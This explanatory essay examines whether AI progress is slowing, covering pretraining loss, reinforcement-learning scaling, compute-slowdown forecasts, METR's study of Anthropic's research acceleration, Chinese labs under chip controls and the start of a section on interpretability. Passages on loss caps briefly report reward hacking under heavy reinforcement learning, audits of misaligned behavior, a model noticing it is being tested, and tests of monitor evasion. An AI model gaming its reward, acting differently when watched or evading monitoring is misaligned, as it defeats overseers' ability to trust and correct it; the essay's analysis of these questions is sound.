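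Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, don't support the claim that larger training runs bring smaller gains. The original GPT-4 scored 31 percent, GPT-4o scored 49 and GPT-4.5 scored 69. OpenAI's Mark Chen said GPT-4.5 had met the company's expectations for its size.

GPT-4.5 disappointed people because other methods had improved faster. OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, was better on most problems. Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI executive, concluded that pretraining was no longer the best use of compute in 2025, though he expected it to become worthwhile again once the easy gains from reasoning ran out. xAI's Grok 3 used roughly ten times as much training compute as the best rival models but was only somewhat better, which Epoch AI's Ege Erdil took as a sign that xAI's methods were less efficient.

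### The cost of reinforcement learning and inference

Developers may have moved from pretraining to reinforcement learning because it was cheaper, but the philosopher Toby Ord argued in several essays in 2025 that reinforcement learning will become expensive too.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord compares how much a model can learn from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of tokens before a grader marks the answer right or wrong, and that mark holds at most one bit of information. Ord estimates that a model can learn a thousand to a million times less information per hour of training from reinforcement learning than from pretraining. The information may be more useful, since it concerns success at real tasks, so the ratio doesn't measure how much ability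 an hour of training adds.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord concludes from charts that OpenAI published for o1 that 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning raises test scores about as much as letting the model use 100 times as much inference compute. The early increases added little to total training compute because reinforcement learning was such a small part of it. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises a run's total compute by 9 percent if it starts at 1 percent of the total, but makes the total 5.5 times as large if it starts at half.

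Letting a model reason for longer also brings diminishing returns, and the extra compute is needed for every question. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested an early version of o3 on a set of visual puzzles in December 2024, using 172 times as much compute raised the score from 75.7 to 87.5 percent, a gain few customers would consider worth the added cost.

Nesov raises the separate possibility that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities that pretraining has already created. He cites researchers who varied how many attempts models got at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better when given a few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. This suggests that reinforcement learning made the models more reliable on problems they could already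 solve occasionally, but narrowed the range of solutions they tried.

Khatri and colleagues (2025) studied the limits of reinforcement learning more systematically in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 chip-hours comparing training methods and found that the success rate followed an S-shaped curve as compute increased, rising slowly, then quickly, then flattening towards a ceiling. On a simple curve of this kind, if a run achieves half the possible gain, ten times the compute would achieve 91 percent and a hundred times would achieve 99 percent.

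The curves were regular enough to use for planning. Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the first half of a 100,000-hour run, and the second half followed it closely. They also found that methods differ in the best performance they can reach, while many smaller choices affect only how quickly training approaches that limit.

A flattening curve therefore shows the limit of one model trained with one method on one set of problems. Khatri and colleagues got a much higher ceiling from a larger model, which needed only a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute as a smaller one to overtake it. That supports Nesov's view that the pretrained model matters a great deal, but it also means developers can get around the ceiling by improving the pretrained model and then repeating the reinforcement learning.

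### What happened after the 2025 warning

In May 2025 Josh You of Epoch AI warned that gains from reasoning models could slow within about a year. According to Wiggers's *AI Reasoning Model Gains May Slow By 2026 Due To Costs, Computing*, Josh You estimated that reinforcement learning was growing tenfold every three to five months, while standard training was growing fourfold a year. Wiggers describes these as gains in performance, but they make sense only as growth in compute. At these rates, if reinforcement learning started with a hundredth of a developer's training compute, it would use nearly all of it within about ten months. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total.

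The arithmetic was sound, but no slowdown in capability followed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. However, most of that acceleration came before the warning, and on the Epoch Capabilities Index it dates from about April 2024.

Anthropic's scores on its own version of the index are a better test because they run to November 2026. They rose by about 16 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and by more than 22 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5.2 in autumn 2026. The scores aren't conclusive, since Anthropic chose the test settings and they cover only one company's models, but a slowdown as large as the one You feared should have been visible.

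The argument that reinforcement learning compute could not keep growing so fast may still have been right. Developers don't publish how they divide their training compute, so outsiders can't tell. If that growth did slow, something else compensated, and data that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 suggest that pretraining made up much of the difference.

### Pretraining loss and ability

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Kaplan replied on December 4 with equivalent data for Claude and compared the losses with capability scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table combines figures from his article as 机器之心 reported them.

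| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased November model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

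The two companies measure loss on different text, so only comparisons within one company mean anything. OpenAI uses code from its own internal codebase.

Reinforcement learning raised the scores of OpenAI's reasoning models with almost no change in loss, and Kaplan sees the same effect on a smaller scale in the Claude 3 models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capability but no upper bound. The table also allows a fairer assessment of GPT-4.5, which scored ten points above GPT-4o. Better pretraining apparently did help substantially, though less than reinforcement learning.

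OpenAI's progress in pretraining had largely stalled by 2025. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) points out that, apart from GPT-4.5, the company's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It then began to fall quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and an unreleased model from November reached 0.732. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

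The exact size of the change is uncertain. METR gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one draws the trend. Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of measurement; thezvi doubts this but does not rule it out. Some people also worry that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which would affect comparisons between older and newer models. Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly, so the change is unlikely to be only a quirk of OpenAI's data.

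The Chinchilla law describes the effect of adding compute when methods stay the same, so none of this contradicts it. OpenAI attributes its faster progress mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a smaller extent to automation. It does not say how much came from compute alone.

Anthropic's figures suggest that very large runs were often unnecessary. The company puts training compute for most of its 2026 models at under 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP each, reportedly including reinforcement learning. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier in future without ever exceeding 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a single run. But Nesov notes that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since the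 figure covers only "most" models. The disclosure shows that capable models now take less compute to train, but not whether the best ones still need a large run.

### When loss falls faster but scores do not

In the 2026 data, the loss of OpenAI's models started to fall several times faster, but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index shows a matching acceleration. This detail favors the sceptics, because the scores should have risen faster too if lower loss were as valuable as OpenAI believes.

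Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation from METR researchers for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures. Models differ in how well they use additional output, such as a long chain of reasoning, and better use of it can raise scores even when loss barely changes. OpenAI's models have relied on reasoning and pretraining improvements in different proportions over time. On this view, reasoning may have driven the scores in 2024 and 2025, and pretraining may have taken over part of the work in 2026, which would keep the overall trend steady. METR presents this only as a hypothesis. If it is right, the returns to reasoning may have fallen after all, at about the time You predicted.

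Pachocki expects lower loss to bring improvements that existing tests miss. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. When OpenAI's models reached about 0.76, they began to solve open problems in mathematics. He expects more surprising abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He also argues that, as loss approaches its unknown floor, smaller reductions will bring larger gains in intelligence. The results so far are compatible with this, but thezvi objects that almost everything about the models improved over the same period, so the mathematical breakthroughs may have had other causes.

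The argument matters for policy because Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits to pretraining loss, and to cross each limit only after they have learned to monitor AI better. Kaplan considers loss a useful early warning but a poor limit. A cap on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked o3, even though o3 is more capable. Developers could also make their loss look worse with almost no downside, for example by changing the last phase of pretraining, because customers don't pay for low loss.

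Kaplan worries more that a cap would push developers towards small models with very heavy reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximize its score rather than do the task as intended. In Anthropic's automated audits, misaligned behavior was less common in its larger models, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. He would combine loss with capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research. He also wants independent evaluators in the laboratories and a waiting period before a new model may help develop its successor.

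### Small errors and long tasks

Whether a gain counts as small depends on the scale used to measure it. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the units of existing AI measures, unlike degrees of temperature, are not constant in size. A fall of 0.05 in loss or a rise of ten points on an index may be a large or a small improvement in what people can do with a model.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha and colleagues, 2025) measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Suppose a task consists of n steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. The model's chance of success is then p<sup>n</sup>, so the longest task it can complete with success rate s has n = ln(s)/ln(p) steps.

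| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent makes the model's longest task ten times as long, though the improvement looks trivial on an ordinary test. The table also supports Marcus's complaint about 50 percent success rates. A model that can complete 69 steps half the time can complete only one step with 99 percent reliability.

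Sinha and colleagues tested whether larger models can carry out longer tasks by having models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total. The models received the plan and all the necessary facts, so they only had to execute the steps correctly. Larger models kept the total correct for many more steps, even when the smaller ones made no mistakes on a single step. But models became more likely to make mistakes once they had already made some, whereas the formula assumes that accuracy stays constant. Increasing model size did not fix this, although models trained to reason before answering mostly avoided it.

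Compounding makes small gains more valuable, but it can't explain how fast AI has improved. Suppose the error per step falls as fast as the loss above the floor in the Chinchilla law, by 29 percent for every tenfold increase in compute. This is a guess, since nobody has established how the two are related. The tasks a model can complete would then become about 1.4 times as long with each tenfold increase. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, so they would lengthen by only 27 percent a year.

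The actual increase has been far larger. Lee's figures for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 imply that time horizons grew about sixfold a year, and even the bottom of METR's range for Opus 4.6 implies more than fourfold. Most of this growth must have come from something other than larger pretraining runs with unchanged methods. Reinforcement learning is one candidate. Marcus credits tools outside the neural network, such as programs that run the model's code and check its answers. These tools let an agent catch a mistake before it ruins the task, so it can complete longer tasks than the formula allows.

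The argument from compounding is weaker for long tasks in a real workplace, where it matters most, because those tasks are harder to check. Naam reports that the length of research tasks that AI completed with 80 percent success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had suggested.

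## Does slower growth in computing mean slower AI progress?

Slower growth in compute could slow both training runs and the search for better methods. Researchers find better methods largely by running experiments, which also need chips, so a shortage could still matter even though developers can now build strong models with fairly small training runs. The size of the slowdown depends on whether research labor, human or AI, can make up for missing compute.

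### A model in which progress follows compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes the most explicit argument that AI progress depends on growth in compute. The argument starts from the trend in the time horizon at 50 percent success, which doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. OpenAI's research and development compute (training and experiments, but not inference) also grew exponentially over roughly the same years.

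Their first equation links a model's ability to the compute and methods behind it:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is a multiplier for the quality of the methods. If A doubles, the developer gets the same result from half the operations. The product A × C is effective compute, and F is the function that turns it into a time horizon.

A second equation, borrowed from the economics of research, describes how methods improve:

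dA/dt ∝ A<sup>1−β</sup> × E<sup>λ</sup>

E is experimental compute. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments speed up the search, and β sets how much harder further improvements become as methods get better. Dividing both sides by A shows that A's growth rate is proportional to E<sup>λ</sup>/A<sup>β</sup>. If E stayed constant, A would keep rising, but its growth rate would fall as improvements became harder to find. A can grow at a steady rate only if E keeps growing, and in the long run A's growth rate settles at λ/β times that of E.

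Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments keep fixed shares of total research and development compute, so both grow at the same rate as the total. That gives

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent. If γ, λ and β stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. These are exponential rates, so half of fivefold growth a year is about 2.2-fold growth (the square root of five).

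The model can be true even if better methods are the main source of progress, as long as those methods come from experiments. Anthropic's success with training runs under 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP doesn't refute it, since the company may have used far more compute to find the methods that made those runs efficient.

The main model's weak point is that it leaves out research labor. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is what limits the search for better methods, partly to keep the mathematics simple. They acknowledge that this assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own methods faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. The model therefore can't be used as evidence against that possibility.

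### The test on Llama and Qwen

The forecast works only if γ stays constant as models grow. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use nearly the same methods and differ mainly in training compute. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope for both families.

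They ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and also inferred time horizons from scores on ordinary tests. This gave them 30 data points across a roughly ten-thousandfold range of compute. After allowing for differences in level between model families and tests, a single slope explained 90.6 percent of the variation.

The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which gave the smaller models far more text for their size than the largest one. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount needed to reach the same loss under the Chinchilla law, which raised the R² to 0.949.

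Their estimate of γ is about 0.45, which means that ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. If errors per step fell only as fast as the loss above the Chinchilla floor, the horizon would be 1.4 times as long.

The high R² makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Both families date from 2024 and lack the heavy reinforcement learning of later reasoning models. The test also covers only the first equation, so it provides no evidence that better methods depend on experimental compute, which is the more contested half of the argument.

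Returns to compute may diminish rather than stay constant. A curve that flattens as compute grows has an R² of 0.972, a slightly better fit to the data than constant returns. If that curve is right, each further gain needs a larger increase in compute, so a slowdown in compute would delay progress more. The delay in reaching week-long tasks would rise from two years to seven.

### What the model forecasts

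To turn the formula into dates, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In these projections, compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028, then more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues assume that growth after 2030 continues at the 2029–2030 rate.

AI agents then complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, they do so seven years later than the old trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth slows.

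Progress has since been much faster than the trend that the model extrapolates. With a seven-month doubling time, the best time horizon would have grown from o1's 40 minutes to about 2 hours 40 minutes by February 2026, well below the bottom of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on this faster trend, concludes that capabilities depend less on compute than people had believed, because reinforcement learning had improved models with little training compute. Still, the post's best guess was a slowdown in 2026 and 2027.

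One can defend the model by treating reasoning as a single large discovery that moved progress ahead of its trend without changing the long-run rate. Experimental compute may also have grown faster in those years than outsiders' rough estimates suggest. But a model that needs either defense within months of publication is a poor basis for precise dates.

### How fast methods improve

The opposing view is that software can improve faster than hardware and will keep doing so, increasingly because AI does the work. Its supporters often cite the speed of algorithmic progress, but published estimates of that speed differ greatly, partly because they measure different things.

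Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given loss on standard texts halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning and everything else developers do after pretraining.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability instead. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They used three generations of Llama to estimate how much capability rises with training compute when methods stay the same, and attributed the rest of the frontier's improvement to better methods. They estimated that better methods gave a sixfold gain each year, or ninefold when they followed the models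 with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models.

Both figures are rough. The original Llama and Llama 2 imply fivefold and fourfold gains a year, while Llama 3.1 implies a 20-fold gain. Extra compute seems to have helped Llama 3.1 less, so the calculation attributes more of the gain to better methods.

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how much less compute a later developer needs to match an earlier one's results. The later developer knows which approach worked, can copy published methods, and can train on text written by stronger models. These advantages make it plausible that the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. The developer at the frontier has none of them, so the estimate is a poor guide to how quickly new abilities will appear.

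| Source | Compute needed to reach | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | A given pretraining loss | About 3 times | 2 to 5 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | A given time horizon | 3.5 times | 2 to 37 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), most capable models | A given score on combined tests | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), most efficient models | A given score on combined tests | 9 times | 3 to 40 |
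| Scher | A level that another developer has already reached | 16 to 60 times | |

The 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues also suggests how fast AI would progress if training runs stopped growing. Frontier models improved by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute fixed, better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year. Progress would then continue at a little over half its former pace if methods kept improving just as fast. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, methods would improve more slowly, because the experiments needed to improve them would become scarcer too.

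Some of the gains that researchers credit to better methods also come from scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that methods had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much efficiency each had added. Combined with estimates from other research, their measurements accounted for less than a 100-fold gain, or about 1.5 times a year.

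Most of the missing gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer, which almost all language models now use. The transformer's advantage is modest in small models but grows enormously with the size of the training run. With this effect included, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a 6,930-fold gain.

If future innovations, like the transformer, help more at larger scales, slower growth in compute would reduce the benefit developers get from methods they already have. Researchers would also find such innovations harder to recognize, since a small experiment would show little of their value.

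### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labor can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is how strongly firms shift from one input to another when relative prices change. If σ is above 1, enough extra labor can make up for missing compute, but if it is below 1, extra researchers eventually add nothing because they have no chips to test their ideas on.

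The difference becomes crucial once AI can do a researcher's job. Better methods then let a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better methods. Whitfill and Wu worked out when this loop would cause explosive growth if the stock of chips stayed fixed. If σ is below 1, growth explodes only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. They consider this implausible, since a constant number of human researchers would then have been enough to cause an explosion. If σ is above 1, growth explodes as long as extra research effort improves methods faster than new ideas become harder to find (λ/β > 1 in the notation of the compute-slowdown model).

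To estimate σ, they collected data on wages, staff numbers, chip prices and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Comparing labor with raw compute gave σ = 2.58, which makes the two good substitutes. Comparing labor with the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models gave σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, hiring more researchers would not speed up progress unless the company could also run more experiments.

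A hypothetical example shows how the same history can support both results. Suppose the price of an operation halves while the largest models come to need four times as many operations, so a full-size experiment costs twice as much. Suppose also that companies shift spending from staff to compute. If compute is measured in operations, they have bought more of something that became cheaper, as one would expect if compute can replace labor. But if it is measured in full-size experiments, they have spent more on something that became more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

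The data can't show which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for experimental compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That makes the number of full-size experiments the same for every company and year, so the lower estimate is especially fragile. Denain and Wu's later estimates suggest that in 2024 OpenAI spent several times as much on experiments as on final training runs. The higher estimate is fragile too, because calculating chip prices a different way lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

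The effect of slower growth in computing therefore depends heavily on how well small experiments predict the results of large runs. If AI researchers get better at designing small experiments, they will need fewer chips for each discovery. But some of the most valuable discoveries, like the transformer, may not show up in small experiments.

### What AI researchers could add

The intermediate case, σ = 1, lets us put rough numbers on the disagreement. Whitfill and colleagues considered it in an appendix. They used estimates for OpenAI in which labor has about two-thirds of the weight in research and λ/β is 0.95. OpenAI's staff was growing by a factor of 1.6 a year. With these figures, halving the growth of compute slows the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. Hiring people makes little difference because staff grows much more slowly than compute.

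AI labor could grow much faster. If compute had been growing fivefold a year and that growth rate halved, research labor would have to grow about 8.4-fold every year, doubling roughly every four months, to keep progress at its old pace.

The same equations can describe research done entirely by AI. The number of AI researchers then grows with inference compute and with the efficiency of the methods. The table shows the long-run pace of progress in time-horizon doublings per year, scaled so that the top row equals 1.

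| Who does the research | Yearly growth in compute | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Human staff, growing 1.6-fold a year | 5-fold | 1 |
| Human staff, growing 1.6-fold a year | 2.2-fold | 0.56 |
| AI | 5-fold | 2.4 |
| AI | 2.2-fold | 1.2 |

If these figures are roughly right, full automation more than makes up for a halving of compute growth, but the slowdown still halves the pace that automated research would otherwise have reached. Progress doesn't explode in this case either, because doubling the number of AI researchers, with experimental compute fixed, raises efficiency by only about 0.64 of a doubling, so each round of improvement is smaller than the last.

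If labor can replace compute more easily than this, the relevant figure is λ/β itself. An estimate of 0.95 from a single company is far too close to 1 to show whether growth would explode. But if labor and experiments are strict complements, even a vast number of AI researchers would barely help.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR went to Anthropic in autumn 2026 to estimate what AI labor has added so far. In the summary republished in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR says a clear acceleration would be surprising, because diminishing returns and the dependence on compute mean some other input would probably have to grow remarkably fast to produce one. Ryan Greenblatt, who forecasts AI progress, had expected a speedup from AI of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi.

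The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

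METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably contributed substantially in late 2025.

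The estimate depends on which data are used. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's own earlier estimate was 1.7 times, and METR attributes the difference to Anthropic's inclusion of newer models that the public can't use. The index also favors tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in ordinary work.

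Even so, an acceleration of this size would have surprised most forecasters a year earlier. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute would start growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent. Anthropic's measured speed-up is smaller and is in test scores rather than effective compute, so it doesn't settle the forecast, but it came three years before the 2029 deadline.

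METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Besides the analysis of bottlenecks, the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, which would help test the compute-slowdown model. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap.

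METR saw no bottleneck, even in experimental compute, but this conclusion covers only the next 12 months. METR has little confidence in it because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

### Researchers' output and the chips behind it

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If research labor really doubled that quickly, it would be growing about fast enough to offset a halving of compute growth. However, METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because employees answered with little thought and individual productivity doesn't translate directly into company-wide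 progress.

A calculation METR (2026) published in July gives a lower figure. Anthropic's output of code had risen eightfold. If researchers used to spend half their time on coding, a standard production formula gives a gain in their overall output of 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or 2.8 times. The estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 times after allowing for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code. The true gain could be larger if AI also helps with other tasks, or smaller if AI-written code is longer than necessary. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions.

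A larger problem is that productive researchers use more chips. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand experimental compute in step with its researchers' output. He uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labor<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>. If AI doubles researchers' output, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast with the same compute and twice as fast if compute also doubles.

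On that reasoning, AI labor accounts for only 55 percent of the speed-up that METR credits to AI. That would be 44 percent of the total acceleration, with additional compute accounting for another 36 percent. METR's finding on training compute doesn't rule this out, because experiments are separate from final training runs.

Tadepalli infers from Anthropic's incentives that the company expanded its experiments. Chips were scarce in 2026, and taking them from customers would have reduced revenue, so the expansion may have been smaller than he assumes. In that case, more of the progress would be due to AI labor. Partway through METR's investigation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety work.

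METR's findings are evidence against the strictest version of the compute-slowdown model, in which labor makes no difference. They don't show that progress would continue at the same pace if compute grew more slowly, because Anthropic's compute kept growing throughout the period.

### Chinese laboratories under US chip controls

Chinese developers have had to work with fewer and weaker chips than their American rivals, so their situation is the nearest thing to a natural experiment. In October 2022 the United States began to require licenses for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections between chips, and Washington restricted that too a year later. It has since loosened and tightened the rules several times.

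DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, showed how much good engineering could achieve under these conditions. According to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took about 3.3×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took more than 11 times as much, yet DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat it on most of the report's tests.

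DeepSeek put the cost of the run at $5.6 million. Many people took this to be the cost of developing the model, but the report explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments from the figure. DeepSeek-V3 is therefore good evidence that better methods can replace training compute, but almost no evidence about whether researchers can find those methods without much experimental compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

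Chinese laboratories have stayed a fairly steady distance behind the frontier despite the chip controls. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025. The compute-slowdown model links growth in capability to growth in compute, so it predicts a steady gap when one side starts with far less compute but both sides' compute grows at the same rate. The steady gap is therefore weaker evidence against the importance of compute than it may seem.

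Chinese laboratories also benefit from other people's experiments, because they can read published research, infer which approaches worked and train on the output of American models. Some of the compute that produced their progress therefore belonged to their competitors. If growth in compute slowed for everyone, the leading laboratories would have nobody ahead of them to copy. The comparison is also uncertain because smuggled chips, stockpiles and rented capacity outside China make it hard to know how much compute a Chinese laboratory has.

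The gap would be more informative if Chinese laboratories' compute grew much more slowly than American laboratories' for, say, two years. A widening gap would suggest that access to the leaders' methods can't replace chips. A steady gap would show that followers can sustain their progress with slower growth in compute, but not whether leaders can.

### What would decide the matter

A laboratory could partly answer this question without waiting for a compute shortage. It could give similar research teams the same AI systems but randomly assigned amounts of experimental compute, then compare the improvements they find after several months. Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials to measure how well labor and compute substitute for each other. Such a trial would still miss discoveries that improve results only in very large runs.

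Whether AI labor can offset slower growth in compute would become clear if a leading laboratory's total research and development compute grew at half its former rate for a year or two while AI did more and more of its research. If the laboratory's progress on a fixed set of demanding tasks also slowed by about half, compute would be the limit. If progress continued at its previous pace, AI labor would be making up for the slower growth. Outsiders could tell only if the laboratory disclosed its experimental compute and the scores of its unreleased models.

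## The case that AI systems cannot be explained well enough

More compute and better methods have made AI models stronger without making them much easier to explain. Some people expect this to limit progress and deployment.

### One neuron, many concepts

Programmers write every step of an ordinary program, so another programmer can usually find out why it did something. A neural network's behavior comes instead from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good. Nothing in that process favors an arrangement of numbers that people can follow.

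When a network processes an input, each of its units, or neurons, produces a number called its activation. Researchers first hoped to find one neuron for each concept, but they found that a single neuron can help represent several. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates this with a network of three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Because neuron 1 fires for both "cat" and "chair", its activation alone doesn't show which one the network has detected.

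This arrangement saves a lot of space in a large network, because three neurons form only three pairs but 10,000 neurons form almost 50 million. However, concepts that share neurons can interfere with each other. If a text mentions both a cat and a chair, all three neurons fire, and the pattern looks as though the text also mentioned bread. The code works well only when few concepts occur at once, which is usually the case because any one passage involves a tiny fraction of all concepts.

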